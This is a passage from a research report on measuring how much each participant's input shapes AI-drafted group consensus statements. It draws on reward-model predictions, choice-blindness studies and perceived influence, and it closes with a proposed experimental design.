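The paper also argues for judging a substitute by people's agreement with the outcome, and not by how closely its words match the original. Matching the words is too strict, because style may not affect the outcome, and too lax, because small errors can compound over several steps. Since the system drafts partly at random, the outcome is an average over repeated runs. Applied to removals, with E for that average and X for all the opinions, the shift becomes

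E[uⱼ(f(X))] − E[uⱼ(f(X₋ᵢ))]

Some live platforms may already produce suitable data. On *Habermolt*, users can edit an opinion that an AI representative submitted for them, and any edit makes the platform recompute the consensus statement. Comparing ratings from before and after an edit would show how much agreement shifts when someone's input actually changes, although people who edit their opinions are unlikely to be typical.

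### Predicting ratings that nobody has given

Collecting all the ratings takes a lot of reading. With five runs for the full group and five with each person's input removed, every member of a group of five has to rate 30 statements. Bakker and colleagues allowed about a minute per statement, so this would take each person half an hour. With 200 participants and a single run, each person would have to read 201 statements.

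A personalized reward model, like the one behind the Habermas Machine's simulated ballots, can predict the ratings instead. Bakker and colleagues trained one that produces a number for each person and statement. They used pairs of statements rated by the same person and trained the model to give the preferred one a higher number. In the usual form of this training, the probability that the person prefers one statement to another follows the Bradley–Terry model, with these numbers in place of the positions. A difference of 0 means a probability of 50 percent, and a difference of 1 means 73 percent. The predicted own shift is the model's number for S minus its number for S₋ᵢ, both calculated from participant i's opinion. It indicates how likely i is to prefer S, but not how many rating points i would lose. Any amount the model adds to every statement's number for an agreeable person cancels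 in the subtraction.

The training data suit leave-one-out comparisons in one respect, because the system had silently omitted some opinions and the model therefore also learned from participants' ratings of statements written without their input. But the researchers discarded every pair whose ratings differed by a point or less, because this made training faster and predictions better. That left 10,434 pairs with clear preferences, while the average gap in the opinion-exclusion analysis was only about half a point.

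On new questions, the reward model picked the preferred statement more often than six simple rules did, such as choosing the longest statement or the one that shared the most words with the person's opinion. The projection that Blair and colleagues learned from votes does a similar job. It got 78 percent of its comparisons right on different data, which gives a rough idea of how well such models work.

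A general-purpose language model can also predict agreement without special training. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), such a model reads a transcript of what a participant said and predicts how much they would agree with a recommendation, on a scale from 0 to 100. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues found evidence that a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than their much smaller fine-tuned model, but newer models may do better.

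Choosing statements by predicted agreement raises real agreement. Participants agreed more with statements that the reward model had picked from 16 candidates than with statements from the same system without this selection step. The model's finer predictions were less reliable. Bakker and colleagues used it to pick one statement for the highest predicted mean agreement, another for the highest predicted minimum and a third by the Bernoulli–Nash rule. In people's real ratings, none of the three scored best on the criterion used to pick it. The researchers think this is partly because the three rules tend to favour similar statements. S and S₋ᵢ will often be similar too, so a small predicted shift between them may not appear in real ratings.

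### How prediction errors enter the shift

Random errors make an effect look smaller. Suppose that 80 of 100 excluded participants would prefer S, and that the model predicts 75 percent of preferences correctly on each side. It will predict that 60 of those 80 prefer S, along with 5 of the other 20, so a majority of 80 to 20 will appear as 65 to 35.

Other errors come from what people leave out of their opinions. A participant may assume that enforcement will be funded and write only about pollution. The opinion then contains nothing from which the model could predict that version C would lose their support. More runs won't correct this, because the model is given the same opinion each time.

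A model may also predict too much agreement with everything. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) built AI versions of 100 human groups that had worked on a logic puzzle, giving each AI agent one participant's initial answer. The agents reached full consensus more often than the people did, by 34 or 44 percentage points depending on how the model was run. The size of this error may differ when agents rate a statement instead of discussing a puzzle. But if simulated participants accept nearly any statement, their predicted shifts in agreement will be too close to zero.

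The opposite error can occur when the reward model that measures the shift also chose the statement. Suppose a group of five likes all 16 candidates equally, but the model's predictions contain random errors that are independent across people and candidates. The system picks the candidate with the highest predicted mean, which is the one the model overrates most. On average, the model overrates each member's agreement with it by 0.79 times the standard deviation of the errors. When the system leaves out participant i, the errors in i's predictions no longer affect the choice, so they average zero for the winning statement. The model therefore predicts an average own shift of 0.79 standard deviations for someone who likes both statements equally. A separate model, trained on other people's ratings, would avoid most of this bias.

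### Asking the participants

It may be practical to measure own shifts by asking people directly, since each member has to rate only two texts. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that used AI to help draft collective statements but not to predict support for them. All participants voted on every final statement on a five-point scale. This was meant to make the result more legitimate, since earlier errors by the AI or the human experts could have undermined the claim to common ground.

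A statement can change its reader's mind, so someone who reads S first may judge S₋ᵢ from a slightly different position. In the 2024 Habermas Machine study, participants reported after 30.1 percent of rounds that their view had moved closer to the group's. Showing half of the participants S₋ᵢ first would balance out the effect of reading order across a group, but not for one person.

People also rate the same statement differently on different occasions. Bakker and colleagues had participants rate every statement twice and kept only participants whose answers were reasonably consistent, 69 percent of those in the evaluations. If a consistent person's ratings still vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of about 1.1. If everyone's true shift were 0.47 points, a study would then need about 45 people for an 80 percent chance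 of detecting it. A single participant's shift would have to exceed two points to stand out from this variation.

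## Which changes do participants notice and regard as meaningful?

A participant who calls a change to a statement meaningful may mean that they noticed it, that it altered how much they support the statement, or that it affects whether they think the group heard them. Agreement ratings measure only support, and the same person's answers about noticing the change or being heard can be quite different.

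### Three questions about the same change

The table gives plausible answers for members of the speed-limit group, based on the invented ratings from the last section. Here D serves as the full statement and S as the version without input from the person who worries about journeys.

| Change | Participant | Notices it? | Agreement before and after | Bears on being heard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S becomes C | Insists on funded enforcement (removed) | Yes | 6, then 3 | Yes |
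| S becomes C | Parent who wants the limit at any price | Perhaps not | 5, then 7 | No |
| D becomes S | Worries about longer journeys (removed) | Yes | 6, then 4 | Yes |
| D becomes S | Wants the limit, dislikes conditions | Perhaps not | 6, then 6 | No |

A change can alter support without anyone noticing it. The parent might read S one week and C the next, and like C better without being able to say what had changed. A change can also leave someone feeling unheard without altering their support. The person who worries about journeys could have given both D and S a 4, because the policy is the same, and still have felt ignored on reading S.

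The distance between S and C is the same whoever reads them, so it may match how much the change matters to the person who insisted on funding or to the parent, but it can't match both.

### Unusual texts and people who feel outnumbered

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* gives a reason to doubt that a measure of influence would single out the same people who feel overlooked. The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, about tariffs and about how AI has changed people's lives, and identified minorities in two ways. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States, and counted everyone who said yes. They also used embeddings to find unusual texts, meaning those with much more empty space around them than their 20 nearest neighbours had. On tariffs, they found 108 such texts, about a tenth of the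 total.

The two groups hardly overlapped. Their Jaccard similarity was 0.090 for tariffs and 0.096 for AI, so fewer than one in ten of the people in either group were in both. One person who felt outnumbered had written that they weren't sure about the effects of tariffs and wanted more data, a fairly common opinion. Another participant wrote a very unusual text about using AI to help ferment kombucha but didn't claim to hold a minority view.

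The overlap is about what we would expect if the two properties were largely unrelated. The paper also gives an "intersection rate" of 0.018 for tariffs. If this is a share of all 1,000 opinions, 18 people were in both groups, and about 110 felt outnumbered. Two unrelated groups of 108 and 110 people would share about 12.

Part of the mismatch comes from the method. For the tariff question, the researchers first sorted opinions into positive, negative and neutral, then looked for unusual texts within each group, so someone on the losing side who gave that side's usual reasons would not stand out. But the participants hadn't seen the other opinions and were comparing themselves with the whole country.

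AI-written summaries represented people who felt outnumbered and people who wrote unusual texts less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap for people who felt outnumbered was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. For people who wrote unusual texts, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size as the unusual one had a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result.

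However, these scores come from DeliberationJudge, the trained model described earlier, not from the participants. The model may be worse at recognizing an unusual opinion in a summary, and the random groups can't rule that out. The study therefore doesn't show that the people concerned would have felt badly represented.

Embedding distance would probably give higher influence scores to people who write unusual texts, because the average moves further when the statement loses an unusual sentence. The kombucha brewer would tend to score higher than the person who was unsure about tariffs. A team that used the scores to find people who felt overlooked would mostly find the wrong people.

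### People who accept the opposite of their own answer

Participants may miss even a complete reversal. Experiments on choice blindness secretly change a person's answer or choice, show it to them as their own, and record whether they object. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did this with a paper survey of moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). When a participant turned the page, a glued-on slip came off and exposed reversed versions of two statements next to the original ratings. For example, someone who had agreed that large-scale surveillance of email should be "forbidden" now appeared to agree that it should be "permitted".

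The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers. For 47 percent of the reversed answers, participants either corrected the answer or said afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53 percent argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who rated their moral convictions as strong were no better at noticing the reversals. People with a strong opinion on the particular statement were better at it, but about a third of the reversals of the most extreme ratings still went unnoticed.

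These edits are much like the one that turns S into B, where changing one or two words reverses the position. Many embedding models also fail to separate such texts, as the hard triplets showed, but for different reasons than people. The participants missed the reversal because they could no longer see the original wording and had no reason to look for a change.

A second Swedish experiment, just before the 2010 general election, tested whether unnoticed changes could affect support. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, asked people about 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. While each participant filled in the form, the experimenter secretly filled in another to favour the other side, then stuck it over the original. Participants corrected only 22 percent of the altered answers they had to explain. Larger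 alterations were no more likely to be corrected.

The experimenter then added up the altered answers to see which coalition they favoured, and 92 percent of participants accepted a result that contradicted their stated voting intention or original answers. On a 100 mm scale, their voting intention moved by an average of 15.9 mm towards the altered result. In a control group with unaltered answers, it moved by 1.7 mm. Ten percent of those with altered answers switched from one coalition to the other, and another 19 percent became undecided.

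An Argentine replication, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), also found choice blindness but no clear shift in voting intentions. The 56 people questioned in Buenos Aires before the 2015 presidential election detected 40 percent of the alterations to their answers, and nobody who had intended to vote for one of the two candidates changed their mind. In a larger online version, participants let 55 percent of 4,848 altered answers stand. Five percent of them changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9 percent of a control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

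Participants who miss changes can therefore either shift their support or keep it. The Swedish participants' support moved although they had missed most of the changes, while the Argentine participants missed over half of the changes and kept their candidate. Some of the Argentine participants said that the questions hadn't touched on what they really believed. Similarly, a participant may overlook the loss of a condition from a group statement because they judge the statement by something else, such as whether it backs the limit at all.

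### Failing to notice and failing to say so

Researchers disagree about what these results show. In 2012, Hall and colleagues considered two easy explanations: the participants had no real attitudes, or the rating scale had failed to capture them. They were reluctant to accept either, because the issues were prominent in the Swedish news and because accepting either would mean that most other surveys were worthless too. They suggested that moral attitudes are more flexible than people assume and that people partly work out what they think from what they appear to have said.

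Another explanation is that many participants noticed but kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this in two experiments with 64 people, who chose between pictures on a screen and then sometimes saw the rejected picture in place of the one they had chosen. Their pupils, which tend to widen with surprise, widened after these swaps whether or not they reported them. Participants also later identified swaps they hadn't mentioned at the time. The researchers call this conclusive evidence of covert detection. That seems too strong for political opinions, since the choices concerned photographs and faces, and some comparisons were small. In the first experiment, only 11 participants had usable pupil data for swaps they reported neither at the time nor later.

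The Argentine data partly fit this explanation. Among answers with similar levels of agreement, people's confidence averaged 74 out of 100 for altered answers that they let stand and 80 for unaltered ones. Rieznik and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that people detected the changes unconsciously. It could equally come from people who had a conscious doubt but didn't bother to raise it.

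People also report more swaps when an error seems plausible. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, had 77 students choose one face from each pair shown on a computer. For two thirds of them, a fake Windows error interrupted the task, and an actor playing the experimenter fixed it either confidently or clumsily. On the next swap, 44 percent of those with the clumsy experimenter said they had chosen the other face, compared with 11 percent of those with the confident one. The groups had hardly differed before the error, and by the last swap the gap had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant.

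*Depolarizing American voters* reports a similar contrast with political opinions. Participants corrected 12 percent of the alterations in one experiment and 41 percent in another. The researchers suggest that people trusted the paper form in the first experiment because paper doesn't normally change by itself, whereas everyone has seen a computer make errors. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so this explanation is a guess.

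A distance measure alone cannot predict whether people will notice a change, because the same change can go unreported by most people in one setting and be reported by nearly half in another. Participants who compare two versions side by side, knowing that they may differ, will presumably notice far more than participants who receive a finished statement and trust it. These experiments altered people's own answers, though, and readers may remember a group statement less well because someone else wrote it.

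### Feeling heard without affecting the outcome

A person can feel heard by a process that their contribution didn't affect. In the main experiment in *AI and Collective Decisions*, 181 people voted on three proposals about work, such as a minimum wage of 30 dollars an hour. About half of them had earlier spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and views. The interview could not change the outcome, because the researchers always announced a decision that went against the participant. Those who had done the interview still felt more heard than the others, by 0.51 standard deviations (90 percent interval 0.25 to 0.76).

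Some participants also explored a display with other people's predicted positions and recordings of their experiences. Those who saw it had a stronger sense that their input mattered, by 0.29 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.54), though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. In follow-up interviews, participants linked feeling heard to being able to express themselves and see how the process used what they said. One wanted to know "how my answers would affect everything", which is close to what a leave-one-out comparison measures. Another used the result to judge whether they had been heard, saying, "When it went my way... they must have listened."

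Nobody in this experiment was shown a measure of their own influence, so we don't know how seeing one would affect their sense of being heard. It could reassure a person who lost the vote but changed the text, or disappoint someone who felt heard but then learned that their score was zero, perhaps only because another member had said the same thing.

People may also misjudge how much a process has influenced them. Participants who saw the display reported larger shifts in their own stance than the others, by 0.32 standard deviations (interval 0.02 to 0.63). A comparison of participants' policy positions before and after showed no clear effect (0.10, interval −0.07 to 0.28). The intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence of a mismatch, but a team shouldn't treat participants' reports that they changed their minds as a measurement of change.

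### Measured influence and perceived influence

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, measured influence on a shared text and asked participants who they thought had led the group. Groups of 24 spent 40 rounds describing an abstract shape in random pairs, gradually settling on common descriptions. AI agents made up from none to three quarters of each group.

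To measure influence on the wording, the researchers found words that people and agents used in each of the last five rounds and checked which side had used them more when they first appeared, adjusting for the size of each side. To measure influence on ideas, they grouped all the descriptions by meaning and did the same for the groups. When agents were a third of the participants, they contributed 60.7 percent of the final shared vocabulary, but their contribution to the ideas was about 0.6 times as large. When they were three quarters of the participants, their measured contribution to the ideas reached 100 percent.

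Human participants agreed less with the final description in the groups with the most agents than in those with the fewest (p = 0.004). They also tended to see more AI leadership in the groups with the most agents, but that difference was less certain (p = 0.060), even though one of the measures had risen to its maximum. This may be weak evidence about people's perception, because a group with 75 percent agents has only six humans to ask. Because the questionnaire covered leadership in general, we also can't tell whether people were thinking of the words or the ideas.

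Participants were also less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it, except in the groups with the most agents. Someone who knows which of two group statements left out their opinion might similarly rate it lower, even if they find nothing wrong with the text. These results come from a game about shapes, where nobody had a political position to defend, but they are a good reason to hide which statement left out a person's opinion when asking that person to compare the two.

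### Which text comes first

The wording of the question can also change how similar two texts seem. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that human judgements of similarity depend on direction. In his best-known example, people find it more natural to say that North Korea is like China than that China is like North Korea. He explained this with a formula. If a is the thing that the question is about and b is what people compare it with, then

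similarity(a, b) = θ · f(A ∩ B) − α · f(A − B) − β · f(B − A)

where A and B are the features of a and b, f gives the importance of a set of features, and θ, α and β are weights. The judgement is asymmetric when α and β differ and one of the two has more features of its own. In the example, α is larger than β, so features that belong only to the thing in question count for more.

Suppose the features are claims of equal importance, θ is 1, α is 0.8 and β is 0.2. S makes three claims, and D makes the same three and adds the worry about journeys. A person with these weights would rate the similarity of S to D as 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 and the similarity of D to S as 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, only because the order of the texts in the question changed.

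Cosine distance and Jaccard distance give one number for both questions, so they can't reproduce such a difference. That isn't necessarily a fault, because a leave-one-out comparison usually works better when it asks people how much two texts differ, without making either the starting point, and varies which one they see first. Tversky studied things such as countries and figures, so the strength of the effect for political statements is an open question.

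### A proposed test

No published study seems to have shown people a collective statement next to its leave-one-out version and compared their judgements with several distance measures, though the search was limited and could have missed one. The closest is the opinion-exclusion analysis by Bakker and colleagues, which didn't compare the texts. The following test is this report's own proposal, and its example results are invented.

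1. Members of many small groups write opinions on questions that divide them. The system runs several times on each group's full set of opinions and several times without each member's.
2. Each member judges a mixture of pairs. Some pairs contain one statement written with a particular person's input and one written without it. An equal number are control pairs, which contain two statements from separate runs on identical inputs. A few contain the same statement twice.
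3. The researchers shuffle the order of the pairs and of the texts within them. They don't tell participants which pairs are which, or whose input is missing.
4. For each pair, participants say whether anything that matters to them differs, rate their support for both versions, and mark the words where the change lies.
5. After finishing all the pairs, participants look again at those that involved their own removal. They say which version better reflects what they wrote, and guess which one used it.

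The question about being reflected comes last because it would prompt people to search for their own words. Participants' guesses about which version used their input show whether the blinding worked. It often won't work completely, since someone who wrote about journey times will recognize that concern. If people who guessed wrongly still preferred the version that used their input, they can't have preferred it because they knew it was theirs.

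The identical pairs show how often people report a change when none exists. Earlier experiments suggest that this rate won't be zero. In the online Argentine survey, participants requested changes to about 7 percent of the unaltered answers and 45 percent of the altered ones. If they would have changed 7 percent of the altered answers anyway, the alterations account for 38 of the 45 percentage points.

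The control pairs show how often baseline variation alone produces a change that people care about. Suppose participants see such a change in 15 percent of the control pairs and 25 percent of the pairs with a removal. Removing a person's input would then account for only 10 of the 25 percentage points. An 80 percent chance of detecting that difference would require about 250 pairs of each kind, and more if each person judges many pairs.

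A distance measure can be scored by comparing each pair of statements in which a participant saw a change that matters with each pair in which they didn't. The score is the share of these comparisons in which the measure gives the first pair the larger distance, with ties counting as half. A perfect measure scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average.

For example, suppose two members of the speed-limit group compare S with all four versions. The member who insists on funding says B and C differ from S in a way that matters, and the member who worries about journeys says the same of B and D. The table gives scores on three measures. The cosine distances are invented, and the other distances come from earlier sections.

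| Measure | A | B | C | D | Score for the person who insists on funding | Score for the person who worries about journeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Claim-level Jaccard distance | 0 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Shift in stance on schools | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |

A measure that gives every reader the same result cannot score 1 for both people, because scoring 1 for one requires placing C further from S than D is, and scoring 1 for the other requires the reverse. The highest average such a measure can reach is 0.875. In a real test, the researchers should estimate this ceiling from how far participants disagree with one another, and repeat some pairs to check how consistent each participant's answers are. A measure that takes the participant's own opinion as input, such as a personalized reward model, could exceed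 this ceiling.

The test should also record false alarms. Researchers could use half of the control pairs to find the distance that only 5 percent of them exceed, then apply this threshold to the other half and to the pairs with a removal. They should count two kinds of false alarm separately. If a control pair contains S and its paraphrase A, and participants see no difference that matters, a measure that flags the pair is too sensitive to wording. If the pair contains S and C, participants may well see a difference, and flagging the pair is correct. But attributing that difference to any participant's input would be a mistake, which only repeated runs can prevent.

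The ratings of support need a separate comparison because a measure may predict which changes people notice but not which ones alter their agreement. A stance measure should also predict the direction of the change. The marked words are useful for checking claim-level diffs and LLM judges that explain their answers, since both can give a plausible number while pointing to the wrong sentence. They can't be used this way to check an embedding distance, which doesn't point to any sentence.

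Results for the removed person, the other members and outsiders should stay separate. In a group of five, four of the people judging any removal still have their own input in the statement. An average over everyone would mostly reflect their views, and a measure could match that average closely yet fail to detect the loss of the one condition the removed person cared about.

Most removals may change the statement very little, so the researchers could add constructed pairs modelled on versions B, C and D. They should report results for these pairs separately, because embedding models that did fairly well on natural texts did very badly on constructed reversals. Measures that learn from people's judgements should also be tested on new questions, because DeliberationJudge was much less accurate outside its training topics.

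Comparing texts side by side shows which changes people can notice when they look for them. To find out what they notice in ordinary use, researchers could show a participant the group's statement, present the version written without that person's input a week later as if it were the same statement, and see whether the person objects. Like the choice-blindness experiments, this would involve deceiving people about their own political views, so it would need ethical approval and a full explanation afterwards. It would also need a comparison group that received the original statement again, because some people will object even to an unchanged text.
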